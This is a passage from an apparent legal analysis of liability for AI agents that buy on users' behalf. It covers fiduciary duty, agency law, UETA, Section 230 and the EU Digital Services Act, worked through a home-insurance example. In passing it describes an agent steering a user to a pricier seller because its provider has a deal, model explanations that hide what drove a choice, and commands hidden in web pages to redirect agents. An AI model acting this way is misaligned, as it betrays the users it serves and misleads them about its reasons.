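The study has other limits. It covers one kind of product, and some of the data are confidential, so outside researchers can run parts of the published code only on simulated data. Its simulations of stricter duties go beyond anything the states in the data had tried. Since 2020, a federal rule called Regulation Best Interest has also required brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary investors when recommending investments, which probably narrows the difference between states.

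Evidence from a change in federal policy supports the same conclusion. In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have held brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments inside them, and found that sales of the most expensive ones fell by about half after the government proposed the rule. Other things were changing in the annuity market during those years, so the rule's effect is harder to isolate than in the comparison across state borders. But this study relies on a different change in the law and a different source of data.

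These studies are fairly strong evidence that responsibility changes conduct, at least in the sale of annuities. Nobody has run the same test on AI agents. Part of the effect should carry over, because firms as well as individual brokers responded to the duty. A company that offers an AI agent also chooses which markets to enter and which products to recommend, and it would have the same reason to avoid recommendations that might lead to a lawsuit. The part of the effect that depends on a broker's fear of losing a career would not carry over.

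The two effects in the model also matter for rules on AI agents. Requiring every provider to file the same reports would raise fixed costs, which might push out small providers without improving the others' advice. If customers could detect bad recommendations and providers could afford to pay for them, making providers pay would affect the advice more directly.

### The checks that are hardest to measure

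The oversight function that human intermediaries most clearly performed was giving clients someone who could compensate them. In the US misconduct data, the median settlement was $40,000 and a quarter exceeded $120,000. The industry paid $589 million in 2011 and $385 million in 2012. But Egan and colleagues had payment details for only 46% of misconduct disclosures, and no good estimate exists of clients' total losses. Clients who never realize they got bad advice don't complain, so settlements could cover most of the harm or only a small part.

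Checks on suitability and conflicts of interest were much weaker. In the Indian pilot visits, an AI agent that asked a few questions about the customer's needs and ignored commissions could easily have done better than the human agents. It would be wrong to use the same low standard everywhere, because brokers who owed a fiduciary duty gave better advice than brokers who didn't, so a user who gives up a fiduciary broker has more to lose.

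None of these studies measured how often intermediaries verify the counterparty or refuse a bad deal. When a broker spots a forged title or talks a client out of a purchase, there is no sale to appear in a sales database. The undercover auditors did not test this either, since they posed as ordinary customers with honest questions. Researchers could send brokers a fake seller or a client who insists on an obviously unsuitable product, and count how many brokers go ahead with the deal. Until someone does, nobody can say how many more bad deals would go through without human intermediaries.

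Record-keeping is also largely unstudied. Regulators can make firms report disputes, as BrokerCheck shows, but those reports do not establish whether an adviser's notes of a meeting are complete or accurate. An AI agent's logs could be far more detailed than a broker's notes, though the user would need access to them.

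## Agency and fiduciary law: whom an AI agent binds and who owes the user loyalty

In the United States, the rules on acting for another person come mostly from state court decisions. Lawyers often start with the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of those decisions published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts don't have to follow it but often do. It covers the deals that a legal agent can make for a principal and the duties that the agent owes the principal. Only people and organizations can be legal agents, so anyone who wants to apply these duties to an AI agent has to identify a person or company that owes them.

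### Authority to make a deal

A legal agent's power to commit the principal to contracts depends on its authority, which can be actual or apparent.

Actual authority comes from the principal's instructions and includes whatever the agent can reasonably understand them to imply. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for no more than $100. A private carrier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. An agent who knows about recent problems with the mail can reasonably pay the extra $20. An agent who spends $150 exceeds its authority and would owe the principal $50.

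Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. If the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission, the principal must honor the contract even if the agent had private orders not to make it. A bar owner who appoints a manager and routinely pays the suppliers' invoices cannot refuse one delivery because the manager exceeded a spending limit that the supplier never heard about. The outsider's belief must come from something the principal said or did, so an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

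A principal can also ratify an unauthorized deal afterwards, for example by keeping the goods. *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (Stern and Greenwood, 2025) suggests a court might ask whether a user ratified an AI agent's purchase in this way.

These rules don't apply directly to software, because the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that the drafters qualified this position with the words "at present" and that some scholars already disagree with it. But recognizing software as a legal agent could make users less responsible for what it does. A principal can sometimes escape a deal the agent had no authority to make, and a user whose AI agent exceeded its authority might try the same defense. Kolt also cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that people could avoid liability for harm by failing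 to control their software.

The two approaches would probably lead to the same result for most purchases. A seller that receives an order from the user's account, with the user's card, has good reason to think the user authorized it. The results would differ if the seller knew about the user's limits, for instance from a signed digital mandate. It could not then reasonably believe that the AI agent was free to exceed them.

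### Statutes on electronic agents

The main US statute on automated deals, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), treats software as a tool. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote it as a model law in 1999, and every state except New York has enacted it. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to electronic records, without a person's review. Under section 14, two of these programs can form a contract with each other, and one can form a contract with an individual, even if nobody looked at the terms.

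A modern AI agent seems to fit the definition. The drafters commented that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results. They had simple programs in mind, such as a bookseller's website that confirms orders. But they also thought that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could interpret the definition accordingly.

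The law is not fully settled on whether an AI agent binds its user. The clearest statement that software "will bind the user of the machine" is in the introductory note to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, not in the sections that states enacted. The same note leaves other law to decide whether a particular record counts as a particular person's act. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which covers interstate commerce, also leaves this open. It protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agents' actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound", according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the US law firm Proskauer.

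Proskauer also sees a problem in a comment on section 14 of UETA, where the drafters wrote that the intention behind an automated contract comes from the "programming and use" of the machine. A bookseller that sets up its own website does both. With an AI agent, the developer programs the software and the user runs it, and the developer may have programmed it to favor a business partner. Proskauer still thinks UETA makes users responsible by default, because they most immediately set the software to work.

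In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under the Model Law, the parties follow any procedure they have agreed on for deciding whose act an automated action is. Otherwise, the action counts as that of the person who uses the system to take that action.

The model law also bars the other side from relying on an automated action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Proskauer gives the example of a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and ends up with 101 two-packs. A shop that receives such an order from an ordinary household might have reason to suspect a mistake. In another of Proskauer's examples, an AI agent with a $100 limit spends £250 on running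 shoes. The user would have a weaker case here, because some running shoes cost that much and the shop never saw the limit.

### Undoing an AI agent's mistake

Section 10 of UETA gives individuals a right to undo some errors. Suppose a shopper wants one mug but types 100, and the shop's website offers no chance to check or correct the order. The shopper can cancel by promptly telling the shop and returning the mugs unused.

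Stern and Greenwood, in the second part of their series, argue that this rule also protects people whose own AI agents make mistakes. If an AI agent buys 100 mugs when the user asked for one, they argue, the user can reverse the purchase unless the AI agent offered a way to prevent or correct the error. They advise providers to let users review each purchase before it becomes final, and note that a provider's terms of service cannot remove the right to reverse it. Under the District of Columbia's version, as reproduced by Justia, the parties may not vary the rule by agreement.

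The section's wording makes this reading doubtful. The right in the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* covers a mistake that the individual makes while using "the electronic agent of another person". The shopper who mistyped the order meets both conditions. A user whose AI agent misread a clear instruction has made no error, and the software that went wrong was the user's own.

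The user has two ways around this, and neither works very well. The first is to argue that an AI agent is only a tool, so its mistake counts as the user's mistake in dealing with the shop's software. The right would then depend on whether the shop offered a chance to correct the order. Most online shops show a summary before payment, and an AI agent that clicked past it had that chance.

Alternatively, the user could argue that the AI agent belongs to its provider, which is "another person", so a badly worded instruction was an error in dealing with someone else's software. But the shop had no part in that error, and nothing in the section suggests that an innocent third party must take the goods back. It would make more sense for the user to cancel whatever they owed the provider.

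The Maine Legislature used slightly different words, "the electronic agent of a person", which could literally include the user's own agent. However, the individual must still notify "the other person" of the error, which suggests that the software belongs to the other side. Stern and Greenwood call these provisions largely untested. Section 10 is probably better read as protecting people who make mistakes with someone else's software, but not those whose own AI agents make errors.

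Those users would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood explain that one side's mistake can undo a contract if it concerned a basic assumption and seriously harmed that side, and if that side had not accepted the risk. The other side must also have had reason to know about the mistake, unless enforcing the contract would be extremely unfair. In their example, an AI agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. A French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the agent had left a note saying that the guest was coming for the conference in Texas.

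### What a legal agent owes the principal

These rules at most let a user cancel a deal. The user can recover a loss from whoever chose badly only if that party owed the user a duty to choose well. The table lists the Restatement's main duties and applies them to a human broker whose client asked for home insurance "enough to rebuild, under $1,500 a year".

| Section | Duty | What it would require of the broker |
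|---|---|---|
| 8.01 | Act loyally for the principal's benefit | Recommend the policy that serves the client best |
| 8.02 | Take no benefit from others without the principal's consent | Tell the client about the insurer's commission |
| 8.03 | Do not act for the other side | Do not secretly represent the insurer in the same sale |
| 8.04 | Do not compete with the principal | Rarely relevant to home insurance |
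| 8.05 | Do not misuse the principal's property or confidential information | Do not sell the client's details to advertisers |
| 8.08 | Act with care, competence and diligence | Compare the policy's limit with the cost of rebuilding |
| 8.09 | Stay within authority and follow lawful instructions | Look for full rebuilding cover within the budget |
| 8.11 | Pass on important facts | Mention a better policy that costs slightly more |
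| 8.12 | Keep and provide accounts | Show what the client paid and where it went |

Because an agent owes a duty of loyalty, the principal does not have to forbid every possible abuse in advance. Riedl and Desai describe an agent with $10,000 to buy 100 widgets who finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for the full $10,000 and keeps the difference. The principal got the widgets within budget and never told the agent not to do this, but the agent has still breached its duty. A legal agent may have to give up a secret profit even if the principal lost nothing.

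The duties also affect what each side has to prove. According to Kolt, the burden is on the agent to show that it disclosed enough to the principal. Combined with the duty to keep accounts, this would help users of AI agents, who seldom have the records they need, but only if some company owes them these duties.

The duty of care is stricter for agents with special skills. Kolt worries that if courts held a specialized AI insurance agent to a higher standard than a general-purpose assistant, large developers might avoid making specialized products and leave that work to smaller companies with less money to spend on safety.

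### Extra duties in licensed trades

In the US, a company that gives investment advice through software can owe its clients fiduciary duties. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers firms and individuals in the business of giving investment advice for pay, with some exceptions. In a 2019 interpretation, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the act, said that advisers must give advice in the client's best interest and either eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. An adviser cannot ask a client to waive the fiduciary duty entirely.

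These rules also cover robo-advisers, which use software to choose and manage clients' investments, often with little human contact. In 2017 the SEC's staff said robo-advisers registered as investment advisers have the same fiduciary obligations as other advisers. The staff advised them to explain what their software does and where it can go wrong, ask clients enough questions to give suitable advice, and test and monitor the software. The duty belongs to the firm, so the SEC did not have to decide whether a program can be loyal.

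An AI agent that recommends particular funds to a particular person could bring its provider under the same act. The provider might argue that it sells a general-purpose assistant and is not in the advice business. That argument is harder to make if the provider advertises the agent as a way to manage savings.

Insurance brokers usually owe less. In California, under *Free* and *Desai*, they must use reasonable care to get the cover a client asked for, but generally don't have to recommend a suitable amount. They can take on a wider duty by agreeing to it or claiming special expertise. An AI agent's provider could do the same through advertising, for example by promising to work out exactly how much cover a house needs.

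EU law is stricter. The 2016 insurance distribution directive requires sellers of insurance to act honestly, fairly and professionally, in their customers' best interests. Its definition of distribution includes comparison websites if customers can use them to buy a policy, directly or indirectly. An AI agent that compares policies and buys one would probably count too, so its provider would have to register and meet the same standards.

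### Where agency law fits badly

Several of the Restatement's duties assume that the agent understands what it is doing. To pass on important facts, it must know what it did and why. Cheong and colleagues cite research showing that the explanations language models give for their answers can leave out what influenced those answers. A homeowner who asks an AI agent why it chose a policy may get a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice. AI agents also struggle to estimate their own costs. Cheong and colleagues cite a finding that the amount of text a model processes can vary by a factor of 30 between attempts at the same coding task.

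Riedl and Desai are more concerned that ordinary training doesn't cover loyalty. Developers commonly train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which overlaps with agency law because a helpful model tries to work out what an incomplete instruction implies. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and picks the $450 offer because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Ordinary training might not prevent it, because the AI agent has done what the user asked and may have said nothing false.

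Riedl and Desai find a second gap in how AI agents deal with sellers. Computer scientists usually study only the AI agent and the person instructing it. Agency law also considers the other side of the transaction. It encourages agents to reveal whom they represent, so that the other side can decide whether to do business with that person and knows whom to hold responsible. Riedl and Desai want developers to treat both loyalty to the user and disclosure to third parties as part of making an AI agent honest and harmless.

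Kolt agrees that agency law is good at identifying the problems but doubts that its usual remedies will work. A share of the profits can motivate a human agent, but an AI agent pursues whatever its designers trained it to pursue. Training it to seek money for itself would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Incentives also work best on people who can do a job but are unwilling, and AI agents often fail because they lack the ability.

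Monitoring is also difficult, because people cannot easily keep up with software that makes thousands of decisions, and checking every one would defeat the purpose of delegating. Kolt thinks other AI agents could help, but they could fail in the same ways. The law's remaining option is punishment, but software has no money, freedom or reputation to lose.

Cheong and colleagues raise the more basic objection that agency law assumes a relationship between two parties. Outsiders can bribe a human broker or try to persuade one, but they can't directly change how the broker thinks. An AI agent's developer and provider can directly change how the software makes decisions, and a dishonest seller may be able to hide commands in a web page that the agent reads. No single party has the control that agency law expects of a principal, and the user has no contract with most of the parties involved.

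Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, focuses on developers, calling them "shadow principals" because they have a lasting and largely hidden influence over software that seems to act only for the user. Agency law already recognizes undisclosed principals, whom the other party to the deal doesn't know about, but a shadow principal can be hidden from the user as well. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had used the same term a few months earlier for platforms and advertisers as well as developers.

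Lee would adapt agency law to deal with these companies. Cheong and colleagues look to statutes that divide duties among several parties. The Investment Advisers Act, for example, coordinates the responsibilities of advisers, brokers and the firms that hold clients' assets. California's Talent Agencies Act requires talent agents to obtain a license and forbids them to share fees with the employers who hire their clients. These laws suggest that involving several parties is not in itself an obstacle if a legislature decides what each one owes.

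### The company behind the software

Most of the objections about motives and punishment are much weaker if the provider is the legal agent. A company can agree to act for someone, hold a license, keep accounts and pay damages. It also responds to financial penalties, as the studies of annuity sales suggest. Stern and Greenwood argue that a user could ask a court to treat the provider as the user's legal agent, and that the court would look at how the user set up the AI agent and what terms the user accepted.

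The provider of an AI agent often does much more than supply a tool. It may run the software on its own computers, take the user's instructions, choose which sellers the software can reach, and collect a commission on the sale. A provider that does all this looks much more like a broker than like a company that sells spreadsheets, which is not its customers' accountant even if they use the spreadsheets to do their taxes. This weakens the provider's natural defense that it only supplies a tool.

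Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts will go this far without a new statute. They argue that a principal must directly control an agent's actions, and that users of AI agents don't have such control over providers. The law may require less control than that. According to the Restatement, a principal's control is always incomplete, and few homeowners could tell an insurance broker how to compare policies. The control that matters is the right to give instructions and end the arrangement. A user can normally set a budget and stop the AI agent but cannot change the provider's hidden instructions, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

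If a court did treat the provider as a legal agent, the user might not have to find out which of the companies involved caused a mistake. Under the Restatement, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. A provider that built its AI agent on another company's model could similarly be responsible to the user for the whole service, and then try to recover its losses from the developer. This is only an analogy, since a developer that licenses a model has not necessarily agreed to act for anyone. Even if a court accepted it, the user would recover little from a provider that had no money.

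Stern and Greenwood mention another possibility, in which a separate company agrees to be the user's legal agent. Some payment companies already do something similar when they act as the official seller of another business's products and accept part of the liability. A licensed insurance broker, for example, could take responsibility for policies that an AI agent selects, which would give the broker a reason to check them.

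### One fiduciary for millions of users

Even a company that can owe users loyalty may have trouble being loyal. In 2015, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating technology companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties to the people whose data they hold. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that these duties would conflict with those that directors already owe to the company and its shareholders, because an advertising business makes more money when it collects more data and holds people's attention for longer. "A fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties teeters on the edge of contradiction," they wrote, in a passage that Kolt quotes. They also worried that calling these companies fiduciaries would make them seem trustworthy and weaken support for more serious reforms.

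The objection is weaker for AI agents in one respect. A social network rarely does a specific job for a specific user, so it is hard to define what loyalty would require. But people do give AI agents specific jobs, as Cheong and colleagues point out. If a homeowner wants enough insurance to rebuild, for example, it is fairly clear what a loyal agent would do.

How much a duty of loyalty to users conflicts with shareholders' interests depends on how the provider makes money. The duty would directly reduce the income of a provider that earns more when its AI agent picks one insurer over another. The conflict is much smaller for a provider that charges a subscription and takes nothing from sellers. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that finance and healthcare companies already owe duties to clients and patients that sometimes override what they owe their shareholders. This shows that companies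 can operate with such a conflict, but not that they always resolve it in the client's favor.

Users can also have conflicting interests. Kolt imagines two AI agents from the same company negotiating, one for a buyer and the other for a seller. Each user wants the company's full loyalty, but the company can't get one a better price without hurting the other. Human agents who represent both sides have to get consent from each. Kolt considers it highly impractical to get informed consent from the thousands or millions of people who might use a popular AI agent. The company could instead keep the two users' information separate and let each AI agent bargain independently. It would then act more like a large brokerage whose brokers work for different clients.

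### The two answers in the insurance example

In the invented example, the homeowner's policy was capped at $250,000, which was $150,000 less than the cost of rebuilding. A policy costing $70 more would have been enough. If a human broker had bought the cheaper policy, the homeowner could not normally make the insurer pay the $150,000 shortfall, because the insurer sold the policy the broker applied for and had no reason to know about the homeowner's instructions.

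The homeowner could sue the broker instead. Under the Restatement, the broker should have followed the instruction to get enough cover, checked the limit with reasonable care, and mentioned the policy that cost $70 more. Since that policy was within the budget, the homeowner could plausibly claim a loss of $149,930, which is $150,000 minus the extra $70. If the broker had also kept the $140 commission secret, the homeowner might recover that too, but the duty of loyalty would add little else unless the commission was why the broker chose the policy. In California, the homeowner would still have to show that "enough to rebuild" was a request for specific cover, not for advice.

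If an AI agent bought the policy, the homeowner would almost certainly be bound by the $250,000 cap too, because Section 14 of UETA allows a contract that no human reviewed and the AI agent was the homeowner's tool. Section 10 probably doesn't apply, and using it to undo the purchase would leave the homeowner worse off, with the $1,380 premium returned but no insurance for a house that has already burned down. UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions wouldn't provide the missing coverage either, even if the insurer had its own estimate of the rebuilding cost and should have noticed the mistake.

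The homeowner therefore needs a claim against the provider, and the $140 is useful evidence. US states generally forbid insurers to pay commission to unlicensed people for selling insurance. If the provider has a license, the homeowner can argue that it owed the same duty as any other broker to get the cover requested. If it doesn't, the payment may have been illegal, but the homeowner still has to persuade a court that the provider agreed to act as a broker rather than just supply software. The provider will probably point to its terms of service, in which it may deny being anyone's agent. A court will consider those terms, but under the Restatement a label in a contract does not settle whether an agency relationship exists.

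## Platform and product liability law: Section 230, the Digital Services Act and defective software

If a homeowner sues the provider of an AI agent that bought too little insurance, the provider may argue that it is not a broker, only an online service that passes on insurers' offers. Laws in the United States and the EU, known as intermediary liability rules, protect online services from many claims about what other people say or sell through them. Legislators wrote these rules for websites that display other people's messages and listings, but an AI agent reads the listings, writes a recommendation and places the order. Even if the rules don't protect the provider, the homeowner still needs a legal reason why it should pay, such as that the agent was a defective product.

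### Section 230 step by step

In the 1990s, American courts gave online services a reason not to look at what people posted. One court released CompuServe from a defamation case because the company had no opportunity to review the publication before it went online. In 1995, a New York court held its competitor Prodigy responsible for a libelous message on a financial message board. Prodigy received more than 60,000 messages a day and could not read them all, but it deleted some for bad taste, which in the court's view made it a publisher, like a newspaper. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski explains in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008) that Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 so that services could remove some material without becoming liable for the rest.

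The main rule is a single sentence in Section 230, which the U.S. Code titles *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. In *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen divides it into three conditions: the defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information, and someone else must have provided that information.

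Most online companies count as interactive computer services under Section 230. The definition includes suppliers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes an AI agent comparing insurance policies.

Whether a claim treats the company as a publisher depends on what the company allegedly did wrong. Publishing means reviewing and editing other people's material and deciding whether to display or remove it. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman sued Yahoo for failing to remove fake profiles of her that a former boyfriend had posted. Section 230 blocked her negligence claim, but she could still sue over an employee's promise to take the profiles down, because that claim was based on Yahoo's own promise rather than its role as a publisher.

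AI companies have the most trouble with Section 230's requirement that the information come from someone else. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. A company that helped write something therefore loses protection for it, even if a user wrote most of it.

Section 230 has exceptions, including for federal criminal law and intellectual property. But where it applies, it overrides state law, which a disappointed buyer would usually rely on to sue for negligence or misrepresentation.

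### Helping to create the content

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. Subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and choose from menus the kinds of people they would live with. The site used the answers to filter searches and to decide which listings to email each subscriber. Two fair housing groups argued that the site was a housing broker doing online what brokers may not do in person.

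The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 did not protect the site's questions, profiles or filtered searches. Subscribers supplied the answers, but the site wrote the questions, limited the choices and turned away anyone who refused to answer. Judge Kozinski compared this to a real estate broker who won't take clients until they say whether they are Jewish. Under the court's test, a service helps develop content if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that a website can keep its protection by offering "neutral tools", such as an open comment box.

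Roommates.com lost this protection but was not held liable, because in 2012 the same court decided that federal fair housing law does not cover the choice of a roommate.

The test would sometimes protect an AI agent's provider. If an insurer's website falsely promises to pay the full cost of rebuilding and the agent repeats the promise word for word, the provider can argue that it added nothing to the falsehood. But if the agent turned a vague statement on the website into a definite promise, the agent supplied the false part.

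### Publishing a listing and processing a booking

In 2017 Santa Monica, California, prohibited platforms from completing bookings for short-term rentals that were not on the city's registry. Violations carried a fine of up to $500, up to six months in jail, or both. Airbnb, which had about 1,400 listings there, and its competitor HomeAway argued that Section 230 overrode the ordinance. They said it would force them to monitor their hosts' listings and remove many of them, because they would not want to display homes that nobody could book.

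Nguyen accepted for the sake of argument that the platforms would remove listings, but the Ninth Circuit still ruled for the city. The ordinance let the platforms display whatever they liked. They only had to check the registry when someone tried to book, and the court considered a booking request "distinct, internal, and nonpublic", even though there would have been no booking without a host's listing.

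In *Ninth Circuit Chunks Another Section 230 Ruling* (2019), law professor Eric Goldman criticized the decision, saying it was misleading for the court to repeat that the ordinance did not reach the listings. His objection is reasonable for Airbnb, which cannot easily separate its listings from its bookings. It is weaker for an AI agent that shops on other companies' websites, because the agent has no listings to remove. For example, a law against buying policies from unlicensed insurers would affect only what the agent buys.

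### Text that an AI system writes

Two rulings on March 24, 2026 show how courts may treat AI-written text. Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, decided both cases, which concerned fraudulent Facebook ads for Chinese penny stocks. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, compares the rulings.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that scammers had used a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's message into new text and images. Judge Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta at that stage of the case because the wording the tool produced was "still the creation of Meta", even though the tool needed the scammers' input. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Seeborg dismissed that case because the scammers alone had written the content and Meta's tools did not favor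 fraudulent ads over honest ones.

The judge also rejected Meta's argument that it did not know about the fraud because software had reviewed the ads. He wrote that Meta had chosen to use software for that job. An agent provider could expect a similar answer if it argued that no employee had looked at a purchase.

In June, Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case, under a federal law that bars many state-law suits over securities fraud. To get around Section 230, the investors had argued that Meta helped make the false statements, but that argument made theirs a securities fraud case. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason.

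Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, disagree with the March ruling in *Bouck*. They argue that a generative tool is as neutral as an algorithm that distributes ads, because it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers and its output depends on what the user types. This argument does not apply very well to AI agents. The scammers in *Bouck* asked Meta's tool to promote a fraud, but a homeowner who asks an agent for enough insurance has not supplied the false statement that a particular policy is enough.

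Several prominent people doubt that Section 230 protects AI-written text. Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, has said it will not be a defense for content that ChatGPT creates, according to Reason. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a hearing, GZERO Media reports in *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that he didn't think Section 230 was "even the right framework", according to Semafor.

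The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation over false statements its AI products made about him, including invented accusations of sexual assault. Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the case but did not rely on Section 230. In July, Judge Adams rejected all three of Google's arguments and let the case continue (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

How Section 230 applies to AI is still unsettled. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a 2024 ruling that X could use AI to moderate posts without losing its Section 230 protection. The law firm expects courts to decide soon whether AI summaries and advice are also protected. Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers algorithmic recommendations. The Second and Ninth Circuits have protected algorithms that recommend users' posts, but the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey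 and Delaware, held in 2024 that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendations to a child.

Even a good Section 230 defense has become less useful in the western states because the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* in August 2026 that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial court rejects the defense. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that companies will have to fight long and expensive lawsuits before they can appeal. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) also criticizes the ruling. The cost of a trial could push a small agent provider to settle a case it would have won.

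Congress has not settled the question either. Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked the bill, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would instead let people sue over AI systems as defective products.

### An AI agent that recommends and buys

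In the insurance example, the insurer described its policy correctly, and the homeowner's complaint is that the AI agent chose the wrong one. That complaint is about the provider's own service, and completing the purchase is much more like processing a booking than publishing a listing. If the AI agent also wrote that the policy met the homeowner's needs, *Bouck* suggests that this statement is the provider's own too. Section 230 probably doesn't protect the provider from either claim.

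The provider would have a better defense if its software had only displayed insurers' own descriptions, sorted by price, and the homeowner had picked one. Sorting by commission would be a harder case because the provider would have chosen a ranking that worked against the user, although courts in California have generally treated ranking other people's content as publishing.

This gives providers an incentive to reduce their legal risk by making their AI agents less useful, so that an agent lists policies without comparing them and leaves the purchase to the user. The user would then also lose the check on whether a policy suits them.

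### The EU's exemptions

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, protects three kinds of service from liability. Article 4 covers companies that only transmit information, such as internet access providers. Article 5 covers services that make temporary copies so that transmission is more efficient. Article 6 covers hosts, which store information at a user's request, and marketplaces and social networks usually rely on it.

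Under the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material that it doesn't know about. If someone sues for damages, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access to it to stay protected. Section 230 has no such condition, so an American platform can often ignore a complaint that would end a European platform's protection.

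Article 8 bars EU countries from imposing a general duty on these services to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look for illegal activity. Under Article 7, a service does not lose its exemption just because it searches for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. Congress also wanted to protect voluntary moderation after the *Prodigy* case.

An AI agent fits none of the Digital Services Act's liability exemptions well. It can't be a mere conduit under Article 4 if it starts the transaction itself and decides what to send. It may host its user's instructions, but it doesn't host for an insurer just by visiting the insurer's public website, because the insurer hasn't asked it to store anything. An agent provider that lets insurers upload their offers would have a better claim to be a host.

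Under Article 6(3), marketplaces lose the exemption from consumer protection claims if they present a transaction in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the seller is the platform or someone under its control. A shopper who buys shoes without leaving Amazon's app might easily think so. In the insurance example, the homeowner would have difficulty making this argument because the policy would normally carry the insurer's name.

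### Which side an AI agent falls on

In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the cosmetics company sued over counterfeit and other unauthorized goods on eBay. The EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace can store sellers' offers, set the terms and earn money from sales, and still qualify for the hosting exemption from liability. It loses the exemption if it takes an active role, for example by promoting particular offers or improving their presentation. The AI agent in the insurance example compares offers and picks one, which is a more active role than placing an ad. It acts for the buyer, whereas eBay was helping sellers, but the exemption depends on neutrality, and the agent is not neutral between offers.

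In other cases, the court has had to decide whether a company is really running a digital service. In 2017, in a case brought by Barcelona taxi drivers against Uber Spain, it decided that Uber was providing transport, because Uber set maximum fares, collected the money and exercised some control over the drivers and their cars. Two years later, the court reached the opposite conclusion in *Airbnb Ireland*. Airbnb did not set the rents, and hosts and guests could have found each other in other ways, so the court found its service separate from the accommodation.

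An agent provider that buys insurance on its users' behalf is more like Airbnb than Uber, because it doesn't set the premium or pay the claims. It is therefore a digital service rather than an insurer, but it must also be neutral to qualify as a host.

The *Airbnb* case also involved a broker's license, because a French tourism association had complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without one. The court held that France could not enforce its licensing law against Airbnb because France had not given the European Commission the required notice. Airbnb could therefore do part of a broker's work without the broker's license. An agent provider that sells insurance would find it harder to avoid regulation this way, because the EU's own insurance distribution directive requires intermediaries to register.

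In *Russmedia* (2025), an unknown person posted an ad on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The company removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had copied it. The Court of Justice held that the marketplace was jointly responsible for the personal data in the ad under EU privacy law. It should have identified ads containing sensitive data before publishing them and checked that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's consent. The hosting exemption did not excuse it from these duties, and the court did not accept that they amounted to general monitoring. Yet it is hard to see how a marketplace could find such ads without screening every ad.

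Under *Russmedia*, the provider of an AI agent that shares a user's medical history with life insurers, for example, could not avoid a privacy claim by calling itself a host. But the decision does not help a homeowner who ended up with too little insurance if their data were safe.

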